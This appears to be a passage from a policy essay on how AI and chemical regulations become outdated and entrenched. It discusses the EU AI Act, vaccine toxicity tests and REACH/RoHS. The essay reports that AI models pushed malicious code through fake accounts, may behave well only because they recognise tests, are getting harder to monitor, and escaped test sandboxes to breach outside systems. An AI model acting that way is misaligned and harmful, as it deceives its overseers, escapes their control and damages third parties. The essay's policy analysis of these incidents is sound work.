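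Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better than Mythos 5 on AISI's scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or greater awareness of being tested. If two organisations that studied the incident closely can't agree, an official who reads only that a model passed has little chance of knowing why.

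A legal duty to run behavioural tests before release is therefore losing some of its value, because a pass is less reassuring than it used to be. The duty becomes too weak if regulators treat a pass as enough to allow release. The problem is smaller for tests of what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, although it could hide one it has.

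Legislators might respond by requiring developers to monitor their models in use. Developers often do this by having another AI model review a model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. But UK AISI also found that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, so a law that prescribed it in detail might become outdated in the same way.

The Code mostly avoids prescribing specific methods. Samwald and colleagues expect developers to use at least the state of the art in most cases, and suggest considering alternative methods for wider use if their safety results are equal or better. A developer that follows the Code can start inspecting a model's internal activity, or stop relying on a test that models can recognize as a test, without waiting for an amendment. A law that required a particular test would hinder such changes if that test took up time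 and staff needed for a better method.

### Harm before release

Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model or system on the EU market or puts it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). This approach works for ordinary products such as toasters, but it may not work for an AI model that could leave the laboratory by itself before release.

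In 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, reached outside computers during testing. In May OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

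#### The argument that the Act does not apply

The research exemption is in two clauses of Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model or system before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

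Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the EU AI Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent enters service by escaping. On this reading, the market trigger has become too weak because it leaves out a stage of development that legislators thought harmless and that is now sometimes dangerous.

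#### The argument that it does

One of the Commission's two replies came from an unnamed official quoted by Bot Mutiny. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The other concerns timing. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its July 2025 guidelines contain the same interpretation, so it did not invent it in response to the incidents. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about the RubyGems incident, which suggests it thinks the reporting duty can cover a test.

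The EU AI Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act therefore starts to apply when a company puts a system to work internally, unless scientific research is the system's only purpose. Testing before that point would remain exempt. Internal use can last a long time. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

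Legislators also limited the exemption for testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an analysis of medical AI, explains that such testing can fall within the Act, though the Act does not define real-world conditions in general terms. Its definition of the testing refers to temporary trials with human participants and official approval. A cybersecurity exercise that accidentally breaks into another company over a live internet connection does not seem to meet this definition, because the break-in has neither human participants nor official approval.

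For a model that has never been on the market or in ordinary use, the Act's wording favours Scannell. A duty that lasts for a model's whole lifecycle doesn't settle whether the Act covers that model, and the comparison with a virus rests more on the law's purpose than on its wording. The Commission's case is stronger if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe, or that employees there were using for everyday work. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model at every stage of development, so a new round of tests on a released model would not restart the exemption. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

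Even if the Commission is right, its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model do little if the model isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another. He thinks regulators should specify which safeguards they could demand, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

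California's SB 53 avoids part of the dispute by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Pistillo contrasts this with the AI Act, which does not mention internal use. A lawyer could still question whether testing a model counts as using it, but nobody has to show that a product reached a market.

### Old duties and new dangers

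The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from the Commission's inquiries. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it then found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents.

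By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, which legislators passed in 2024, was enough for officials to start asking these questions without an amendment to deal with agents that escape or models that are difficult to monitor.

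The Code is similarly flexible. Developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a serious incident or near miss, involving the developer's own model or a similar one, that points to an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face could therefore oblige Anthropic or Google to review its own framework.

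Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, believes existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In its FAQ on the EU AI Act, the European Commission also says the Act's definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, however, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that legislators didn't have agents in mind, and find critical gaps in how the Act deals with performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. These positions are partly compatible, because a law can cover agents and still be vague about what their developers should do.

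In *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which the Ethics Advice Mechanism published in November 2026, the EU's scientific and ethics advisers argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and that regulation should evolve in step with the technology. But they also want governments to enforce the AI Act effectively and avoid weakening existing law.

How far broad duties stretch remains unproven, and proving a violation of one is much harder than requesting information under it. As of December 6, 2026, formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic had not begun but were possible that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count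 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a point that lawyers dispute.

A broad rule also leaves the regulator, rather than the legislature, to keep it current. The regulator has to decide what adequate risk reduction means for agents that can find their way onto the internet. If it lacks the expertise, a developer's own answer will usually stand. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Practice under a broad duty can therefore become outdated even if the wording does not, and this is harder to notice than an obsolete number.

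### Which kinds of rule age fastest

Fixed numbers used as proxies become outdated fastest, especially when no official can override them. SB 53's compute threshold is more at risk of becoming outdated than the AI Act's because officials can't override it, even though it is newer and ten times higher. A trigger tied to a commercial event, such as the first sale in Europe, works until companies start doing risky things at another stage. A rule that requires a particular test or monitoring technique stays current for about as long as the technique does. Duties that name a risk but leave the method open become outdated most slowly, provided the regulator keeps updating its guidance on what they require.

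The AI Act's duties on systemic risk are broad, but a compute threshold and a model's placement on the EU market largely decide who must meet them and when. Rewriting the Code of Practice to cover a new danger would not help with a model that never met those conditions.

Most of the outdated requirements found so far have become too weak, which a willing developer can fix alone, for example by building better containment for its tests. Requirements that have become useless matter more for lock-in. The clearest candidates are full assessments of models that were cheap to train past 10²⁵ FLOP and are nowhere near the frontier. The EU already lets developers contest these assessments one model at a time.

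## Why a requirement persists until the last regulator drops it

The third premise is that an outdated requirement lasts longer because other regulators have adopted it. This can happen even if nobody defends the requirement. A company that runs one process for every market has to satisfy all its regulators, so it must carry out any duty that at least one of them imposes, and it can stop only when the last of them drops that duty.

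A company that wants to replace an old test with a better one has to keep running the old test until every regulator that requires it accepts the replacement.

### How long the last repeal takes

Suppose five regulators act independently, and each takes five years on average to add a duty or to drop one. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, so a regulator's chance of acting in the coming year doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. Any of the five could move first, so the first one adds the duty after 5 ÷ 5 = 1 year on average.

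Now suppose that all five hold the duty and it becomes useless. The first repeal again comes after one year on average, but the company can't stop, because four regulators still require the duty. The second repeal takes another 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 years, and the remaining three take 1.67, 2.5 and 5 years. On average, the last regulator drops the duty after

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11.4 years.

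The duty takes one year to enter the baseline and more than eleven years to leave it, even though each regulator repeals rules as quickly as it adopts them.

| Number of regulators | Average time until the first adds the duty | Average time until the last drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 11.4 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 14.6 years |
| 20 | 3 months | 18.0 years |

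Each extra regulator adds less delay than the one before, provided they are all equally fast. A single slow regulator adds much more delay. If four regulators each take five years on average to repeal a requirement and a fifth takes twenty, the last repeal comes after about 22.8 years on average.

Regulators also watch one another, so the assumption of independence is too strong. Suppose one of the five leads, dropping the requirement after five years on average, and the other four each follow after an average lag of one year. The last follower acts about 2.1 years after the leader on average, so the requirement disappears after about 7.1 years instead of 11.4. If the average lag is three years, the total is 11.25 years, almost as long as without a leader. If the leader takes ten years, the total is about 12.1 years even with one-year lags.

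### Why copying by governments matters more

But if only one regulator imposes the duty and companies apply it worldwide to save money, it ends everywhere when that regulator repeals it. That takes five years on average, no longer than if companies had never applied it abroad. If four other governments have copied the duty into their own law, as many have copied EU data protection law, companies must follow it until all five repeal it, and the average rises by 6.4 years. A requirement is therefore more entrenched when governments copy it than when only companies adopt it. For AI, how long a requirement lasts depends largely on how many regulators come to impose it.

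In the version with independent regulators, the company's practice lasts longer, but no legislature revises its own law more slowly because others have copied it. Customers in a country that repealed the duty years ago may still pay for it, or wait longer for a product, because of a law elsewhere.

This assumes the company keeps a single process for all markets. A company that drops the duty in each market as soon as local law allows will avoid most of the delay, so how long a useless duty survives in practice depends on which approach companies take.

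### The abnormal toxicity test

The abnormal toxicity test for vaccines, also known as the general safety test or innocuity test, is a requirement that regulators have abandoned one at a time. A laboratory injects a sample from a finished batch into mice, guinea pigs or both. The batch passes if no animal dies, falls ill or shows a relevant change in weight within seven days (Lei, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020, *Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia and WHO recommendations*). Details vary between countries.

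The test dates from the early 1900s, when laboratories had few other ways to analyse a serum. They used mice to detect excess phenol, a preservative, and guinea pigs to detect tetanus toxin, according to EFPIA's *Rationale for Removing Abnormal Toxicity Testing* (2015), a position paper from the European drug industry federation. Regulators later turned the test into a general check for contaminants. It appeared in the first US Code of Federal Regulations in 1938, before the country had modern rules for drug manufacturing, according to an FDA proposal that JURIST reproduces.

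Chemical analysis and controlled manufacturing now do what the test was meant to do, and the test is unreliable. Laboratories that tested identical batches got significantly different results. Some protocols give a guinea pig a full human dose, about 150 times what a person receives relative to body weight. In one of EFPIA's examples, an oral children's vaccine failed because a national protocol required the laboratory to inject it into a vein, where its high sugar content made the animals react. A false alarm like this can delay a batch that patients need.

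Drug companies would save money without the test, but government scientists have reached the same conclusion. *Analysis of historical data to accelerate deletion of Abnormal Toxicity Test requirement*, by Kumar, Deeba and colleagues at India's National Institute of Biologicals, reviewed ten years of the institute's results for 4,813 batches of vaccines, blood products, enzymes and hormones. The testing used 33,637 animals. In 30 cases one guinea pig died, but all 30 batches passed when the laboratory repeated the test. With no failures in 4,813 batches, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,600.

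A record without failures doesn't prove that a test is useless, since the batches may all have been clean. The argument for removing it also depends on the other controls, which can detect specific contaminants more reliably. However, Kumar and colleagues mention that cephalosporin antibiotics often failed the test in Russia. Some of those failures may have been false alarms, like the one with the sugary vaccine, and none involved a vaccine or other biological product.

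### Removal by one authority after another

Europe began early, removing the test from routine checks in more than 80 monographs, the official standards for individual products, in 1998, according to slides by Catherine Milne, an official at EDQM, the body responsible for the European Pharmacopoeia (Milne (2025), in *Safety tests for vaccines*). EDQM's *Suppression Test Abnormal Toxicity Ph.Eur* (2017) announced that the Pharmacopoeia's governing commission had endorsed the test's "complete suppression" in November 2017, and the change took effect in January 2019. The full removal took about twenty years. Most of that delay arose within a single authority, so it probably reflects ordinary slowness rather than entrenchment.

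The United States removed the general requirement in 2015. FDA's *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations That Are Duplicative of Requirements* (2015) gives as one reason that individual product licences already specified the tests manufacturers had to run.

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes nonbinding guidance that many national regulators adopt. Its guidelines began to allow exceptions to the test around 2000. In 2016 a regulator asked WHO's expert committee to delete the test. The committee expected Europe's planned deletion to encourage others, but it left the decision to national regulators because manufacturing standards varied between countries. In 2018 it recommended leaving the test out of all future WHO documents and disregarding it in the old ones. In 2020 Lei and colleagues reported that China, Japan and Russia still required it.

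This history is closer to the calculation in which regulators follow leaders than to the one in which they act independently, because WHO's committee considered what the United States and Europe had done. Early removals can therefore speed up later ones, which works against lock-in, but the followers in this case were slow.

### What manufacturers did

In July 2021 a British research centre that promotes alternatives to animal testing began a survey of vaccine and biological drug manufacturers. Lilley, Coppens and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing*, report 30 complete responses from 25 manufacturers. (The 3Rs are the replacement, reduction and refinement of animal tests.)

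One question was whether companies varied their methods by region. It covered animal tests in general, including many that have a modern alternative. 66% of respondents said they ran only the animal tests, because regulators in every region accept those. Another 32% said they ran non-animal tests where regulators would accept the results and animal tests everywhere else. The first group behaved as the simple mechanism predicts, but the second found it worthwhile to treat markets differently.

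The survey also found that 80% of respondents knew WHO had removed the abnormal toxicity test, yet 57% still ran it, so at least 37% knew and tested anyway. The test needs no replacement, so a company could have stopped running it wherever the rules allowed. Lilley and colleagues explain that a manufacturer selling one product in several countries may have to keep an animal test "if even a single regulatory authority still requires it".

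Lilley, Bruysters and colleagues (2023) questioned regulators for a companion paper. Of 13 national authorities, 11 didn't request results from the abnormal toxicity test, but nine of the 13 received them, so at least seven were receiving results they hadn't requested. Companies testing every batch to satisfy regulators elsewhere could explain this, but so could old licences that still listed the test.

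Both surveys are small, and neither has a known response rate. In the manufacturers' survey, 21 of the 30 responses came from the Asia-Pacific region, which includes China and Japan, two of the countries that still required the test in 2020. A manufacturer there might have run the test only because its home regulator required it, which would not be evidence of a global baseline. Lilley and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were answering for a whole company or for one location, so they drew no conclusions about regions. The 57% shows that the test was still common among these manufacturers, but not how many would have stopped if one foreign regulator had dropped the requirement.

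Other evidence indicates that some companies did separate their markets. EFPIA wrote in 2015 that batches already released for Europe or the United States needed the abnormal toxicity test before companies could sell them in China or Russia. A company that adds the test only for those two countries spares its other customers the cost. *Conference report WHO informal consultation on the draft WHO Guideline* (Feavers, Lei and colleagues, 2025) records that industry representatives at a WHO meeting in February 2025 still complained of "double testing" because of different national requirements.

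Vaccine makers can save money by separating markets because every batch needs its own test. AI developers have less to gain because one test of a shared model covers every market. Such a test is therefore more likely than a vaccine test to persist until the last regulator drops it. It may also waste less money, since the developer pays once per model, however many people use it.

### The paperwork of stopping

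A rival explanation for the test's survival is that each vaccine has its own licence in each country, and that licence can require the test even after the general rule has gone. The FDA's repeal in 2015 did not change existing licences. FDAnews' *FDA Repeals GST Regulations, Plans on Removing Obsolete Biologics Procedures* reported that manufacturers whose licences included the test had to keep running it until the agency approved an amendment. Lilley and colleagues list licences as one of three likely reasons manufacturers still run the test, along with countries that still require it and WHO documents that still mention it. They add that changing a licence can significantly delay a product's release.

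A manufacturer that sold a vaccine in only one country would still have to amend its licence, so this part of the delay is not entrenchment. But as long as one regulator requires the test, a company that uses one process for every market saves nothing by amending its licences elsewhere, so it has a reason to put off the applications. That can lengthen the delay, because the company may still have years of applications left when the last regulator drops the test.

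The difference between old and new products suggests that licences matter. At the 2025 meeting, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations reported that companies already check the quality of products in development without animals, but find this harder for older products. If holdout regulators were the only cause, companies would probably have similar trouble with new products sold in the same countries. However, manufacturers also understand the composition of older products less well, which makes it harder to show that a modern test is adequate.

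Comparing countries could separate the two explanations better than either survey does. In Brazil, manufacturers can stop the abnormal toxicity test for a licensed vaccine after informing the regulator, while in India they must apply for a change to the licence. If companies kept testing vaccines for Brazil as often as vaccines for India, paperwork would be an unlikely reason for the continued testing.

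The EU, California, New York and Illinois do not require a separate licence for each general-purpose AI model. A developer could stop a useless test as soon as no applicable law or commitment in its own safety framework required it. To the extent that licences prolonged the use of the abnormal toxicity test for vaccines, a useless AI test would be dropped sooner than the vaccine case suggests.

### Where removal stands

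Japan began exempting some vaccines from the test in 2008 and had removed it for all products by March 2023, more than seven years after the American repeal. Indonesia has also dropped its requirement. But Feavers and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 meeting noted the "slow implementation worldwide" of WHO's advice.

WHO then tried to deal with its own outdated documents. Of the 81 that the British centre reviewed, 63 included some kind of animal test. Revising them one by one would have taken a long time, so in October 2025 WHO adopted *Guidelines on the replacement or removal of animal tests*, which supersedes the corresponding advice in all its earlier documents. An appendix lists the documents that mention the innocuity test, according to slides by a WHO scientist (Lei, in *Brief Introduction of WHO Guidelines on the replacement or removal*). National regulators still have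 to change their own rules.

China, one of the largest holdouts, has relaxed its position. Its drug regulator, the NMPA (2025), brought a new edition of the Chinese Pharmacopoeia into force on October 1, 2025. Manufacturers of biological products now apparently decide from a risk assessment whether to keep the test, according to *Chinese Pharmacopoeia 2025 Edition Implementation Announced*, a summary by the consultancy Cisema. The regulator also requires companies to keep running any extra tests in a product's own registration, so Chinese manufacturers may face the same paperwork as American ones did in 2015.

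In 2024 Kumar and colleagues still listed Russia among the countries that required the test. Their information on Japan was out of date, so the entry for Russia may have been too. They also reported that India had removed the test from many vaccine standards but kept it for some blood products, enzymes and hormones.

Animal vaccines have a similar history. In 2013, Europe abolished a batch safety test on the target species, such as dogs or cattle. But most countries still have specific requirements for such tests, according to conference slides from the IABS, an international association for biological standards. South Korea still requires the target-species test.

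## Sunk investment and the defence of existing rules in chemicals

An outdated requirement can also survive because companies want to keep it. A manufacturer that has redesigned its products to meet a rule has already paid most of the cost, while a rival that wants to enter the market still has to pay. Repealing the rule would remove that advantage, and replacing it could force the manufacturer to pay for a second redesign. Even a company that isn't worried about rivals may prefer the existing rule because it has planned its factories around it.

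Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemicals rule costs each producer €30 million to meet at first and €1 million a year afterwards. Scientists then develop a better method that would cost €10 million at first and the same €1 million a year. A company that hasn't entered the market yet would prefer the new method, which would save it €20 million. A company that already complies can't recover its €30 million, so a rule requiring the new method would cost it another €10 million and save it nothing. It therefore has a reason to oppose the change, even though the change would make the product safer and the market cheaper to enter.

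Now suppose the rule has become useless and the legislature considers repealing it. Repeal would save the complying company €1 million a year, but it would also let new rivals start up without spending €30 million. If their competition would reduce the company's profit by €3 million a year, the company gains by defending a rule it knows to be useless. In general, it gains from keeping the rule when *p* > *r*, where *p* is the yearly profit the rule protects and *r* is the yearly cost of complying.

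Adoption abroad affects this calculation in two ways. A company that follows an EU rule in all its factories may have to convert all of them when the rule changes, so a replacement costs it more. Copying by other governments can also raise *p*, because foreign rivals then have to comply too. But if Brazil has copied the rule, EU repeal threatens the company's profits in Brazil only if Brazil would repeal its version too. If the company follows the rule in Brazil only by choice, the rule doesn't protect it from rivals there in the first place.

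The first payment keeps rivals out only if it is large. A quality-management system under the AI Act costs a few hundred thousand euros, which might deter a small company that builds hiring software, but not a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

### How users get stuck with a standard

Economists have studied a similar problem with technical standards. They call an outcome path dependent if it depends on earlier choices as well as present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* discusses the example of the standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the first modern railways. Engineers have usually favoured wider gauges since then, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's.

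None of the original track or rolling stock remains in use, so its durability can't explain why the gauge survived. Paul David, one of the economists who developed the theory, gave three conditions for this kind of persistence: the parts of a system must fit together, each user benefits when others use the same standard, and investments are hard to reverse. Puffert calls persistence that rests only on durable equipment the "most trivial" form, because it ends when the equipment wears out. By the same reasoning, money spent on compliance should make a company defend a rule only while the factory, product design or test data it paid for is still in use.

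W. Brian Arthur, the theory's other main developer, showed how users could settle on the worse of two techniques. In his example, each technique becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

| Earlier adopters of the technique | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technique A to the next user | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Value of technique B to the next user | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

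The first user chooses A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 4. This choice makes A more attractive to the second user and leaves B unchanged, so everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions, the next user gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had all chosen B.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked when an industry could become trapped in an obsolete standard even though a better one exists. If all the firms prefer the better standard and know that the others do too, they switch. If each is unsure what the others want, they may all wait, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, added that when a transition must be gradual, the firms that move early bear more than their share of the burden of temporary incompatibility. They also described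 the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which an industry switches too readily because those who switch ignore the harm to users who remain on the old standard.

A legislature can overcome this inertia at home by ordering every company to switch on the same date, but no one can order several governments to switch together. The first government to replace a widely copied rule may leave its exporters with two sets of requirements until the others follow, so governments have a reason to wait.

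#### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history affects which standard people use, but deny that this shows a mistake. They point out that the surviving standard may be as good as any other, or may have turned out worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known about at the time. They see a failure only where people could have recognised and reached a better outcome at an acceptable cost but did not, and they consider such cases very difficult to establish.

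The best-known account that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute is David's history of the QWERTY keyboard. David argued that QWERTY survived because of when it was adopted, even though the rival Dvorak layout was much faster. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. They argue that keeping QWERTY is the efficient choice if retraining typists costs more than the extra speed is worth.

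Puffert replies that path dependence matters most where people must commit before they know which option is better. David went further and called the category of avoidable failure incoherent.

Liebowitz and Margolis's standard is useful for judging regulations. An old requirement does avoidable harm only if a better one is known and would be worth switching to, even after counting what companies would have to spend. But one of their reasons for optimism doesn't carry over to law. The owner of a better technique can sell it below cost to win the first users and recover the money later, but no one can profit this way from a better regulation because no one owns it.

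### How far EU chemical rules have spread

Two EU laws on chemicals have had wide influence abroad. REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since 2007, requires companies that make or import chemicals to gather data on the chemicals' properties, register the chemicals in a central database and manage the risks. The RoHS directive, which has applied since July 2006, restricts hazardous substances in electrical equipment, including lead, mercury and cadmium. Lead, for example, may make up no more than 0.1% of any single material in a product.

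These laws reach foreign companies through their customers. *The Policy Impact of Product-Related Environmental Regulations in Asia* (Michida, 2014) gives the example of a chair made of wood, metal, plastic and cloth. To sell it in Europe, the manufacturer needs to know which chemicals each supplier used, and each supplier has to ask its own suppliers. Some suppliers may not know their parts will end up in Europe.

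Michida and two colleagues surveyed 370 manufacturers in Penang, Malaysia, in 2012 and found that 61% had taken steps to comply with rules on chemicals in products. The share was 78% among foreign-owned firms and 56% among local ones. About 9% of the firms had had a customer reject their goods because of the chemicals in them. Michida argues that compliance is an entry barrier for smaller firms in developing countries, because large multinationals have begun to choose only suppliers that can meet the rules. Companies that already comply would want to keep that barrier, though only 1.8% of the Penang firms had changed the markets they sold to.

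Other governments copied the EU's RoHS directive quickly but loosely. Japan introduced its version in the same month the EU's took effect, and China, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam followed between 2007 and 2012. Japan's version lets companies exceed the limits if they put an orange label on the product. China's first version also relied on labelling, and Thailand's was voluntary. A change to the EU's limits would not automatically conflict with all of these rules, because some never prohibited the substances.

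Michida (2013), in *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia*, writes that some governments copied EU rules to help exporters keep their access to Europe, while others wanted to keep out goods that Europe would reject. Thai industry itself asked for a national version, partly to avoid having to meet several different standards. Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, compared countries statistically and found that competition for export markets and communication between countries helped explain which governments aligned their rules with the EU's REACH regulation.

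### The revision that the Commission abandoned

The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020. A June 2026 background note, the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), lists the gaps it was supposed to close. Many registration files did not comply with the law, regulators needed better ways to identify the most hazardous substances, and the procedures for authorising and restricting them were too complicated. REACH also deals mainly with one substance at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. One proposal would have added a "mixture assessment factor", a safety margin for combined exposure, as Lorusso (2026) explains in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

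The Commission consulted the public in early 2022, then postponed its proposal several times. When officials presented their latest ideas in April 2025, Cefic, the European chemical industry's main trade association, said the ideas would "massively increase the administrative burden" and complained that most were identical to proposals from three years earlier.

In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first version of the assessment for the REACH revision. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025), a note from the fragrance industry association, cites reports that the board found the justification and the analysis of competitiveness insufficient. National governments were still pressing for a revision, but the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, could not give them a date when environment ministers met that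 October, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

On April 27, 2026, Roswall told a committee of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen REACH. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) quotes her as saying that it would not be helpful "at a point where we need certainty and predictability". Cefic and Germany's chemical industry association, VCI, welcomed the decision. The Council's note gives a similar reason, reporting that companies had repeatedly asked for "regulatory stability and predictability to underpin investment decisions".

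This looks like the behaviour the theory predicts, since companies that had invested under one set of rules asked the legislature not to change them. Britain's separate chemicals register also suggests that companies treat past and future compliance costs differently. After leaving the EU, Britain set up its own version of REACH, which requires companies to submit data to a British agency. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Extension of the UK REACH Submission Deadlines* records that the original deadline was October 2023 and that the government extended it after industry objected to the cost. The deadlines now run from October 2029 to October 2031. Companies resisted this register before they had paid for it, although in principle it would also have burdened their future rivals.

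### What the EU changed anyway

While the revision stalled, other changes to chemicals law went through. Between 2022 and July 2026, the Commission adopted 11 restrictions on hazardous substances under REACH, with six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). It can make such changes by "comitology", amending a law's technical annexes with a committee of national officials, without a full new law.

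The Commission now plans to use comitology for part of what the revision would have done. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission could still require more safety data on chemicals that companies make in small quantities. It could not require companies to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, because that would need a full legislative change. Amendments to annexes can still have large effects, as the EU showed when it used one to add new hazard classes to its chemical labelling law. Lorusso thinks the mixture factor might also return by this route.

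Full legislation could also move quickly when it made compliance easier. On July 8, 2025, the Commission proposed simpler rules for labelling chemicals, cosmetics and fertilisers. The Brussels Times reported in *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) that ministers had approved them by November 19, 2026. The measure also delayed stricter labelling duties from 2028 to 2030.

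| Change | Procedure | Main effect on companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on single substances | Committee | Stricter | 11 adopted since 2022 |
| Simpler labelling of chemicals | Full legislation | Looser | Ministers approved it about 16 months after the proposal |
| Revision of REACH | Full legislation | Mostly stricter | Commission gave up after five and a half years without publishing a proposal |

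The 11 restrictions and the failed revision concern the same law, which other countries had copied to the same extent in both cases. Adoption abroad therefore can't by itself explain why the restrictions passed and the revision didn't. The procedure and the number of companies affected are more plausible explanations. A restriction on one substance affects relatively few producers, while a duty to register polymers would have affected much of the plastics industry.

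### Exemptions that expire on paper

RoHS, by contrast, puts expiry dates on its exemptions, which let manufacturers use a restricted substance for certain purposes, such as lead in the glass and ceramic parts of electronic components. If no one applies to renew an exemption, the restriction takes full effect. In principle, the expiry dates make the EU reconsider whether manufacturers still need the substance.

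According to the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, an exemption stays valid while the Commission considers an application to renew it. Companies must apply at least 18 months before the expiry date, and a decision takes 18 to 24 months. If the Commission refuses, companies get another 12 to 18 months to adapt. When companies apply at the last permitted moment, the exemption will therefore last one to two years beyond its expiry date, even if the Commission rejects the application and keeps to its own timetable.

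Renewal decisions often take longer. GreenSoft Technology, which sells compliance software, reported that companies applied to renew several heavily used exemptions as early as November 2019, and that those exemptions had had no effective expiry date since then. The Commission was still collecting comments on its draft decisions in February 2025. The exemptions for lead in glass and ceramics were due to expire between 2021 and 2024, depending on the equipment, but the EU did not pass their replacements until 2025, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU new RoHS exemptions passed* (2025).

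It is harder to establish how often the Commission renews exemptions than how slowly it decides. Its 2025 drafts would have renewed some exemptions, split others into narrower ones with different expiry dates, and refused a few uses. Oeko-Institut's *Study to assess requests for a renewal of nine (9) exemptions* counted sixteen applications for the nine it assessed. But the institute studied those nine because companies had applied to renew them, so we can't use them to estimate what share of exemptions expire because nobody applies. The Commission publishes a table of every exemption it has granted, according to *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. A researcher could calculate a renewal rate from that table.

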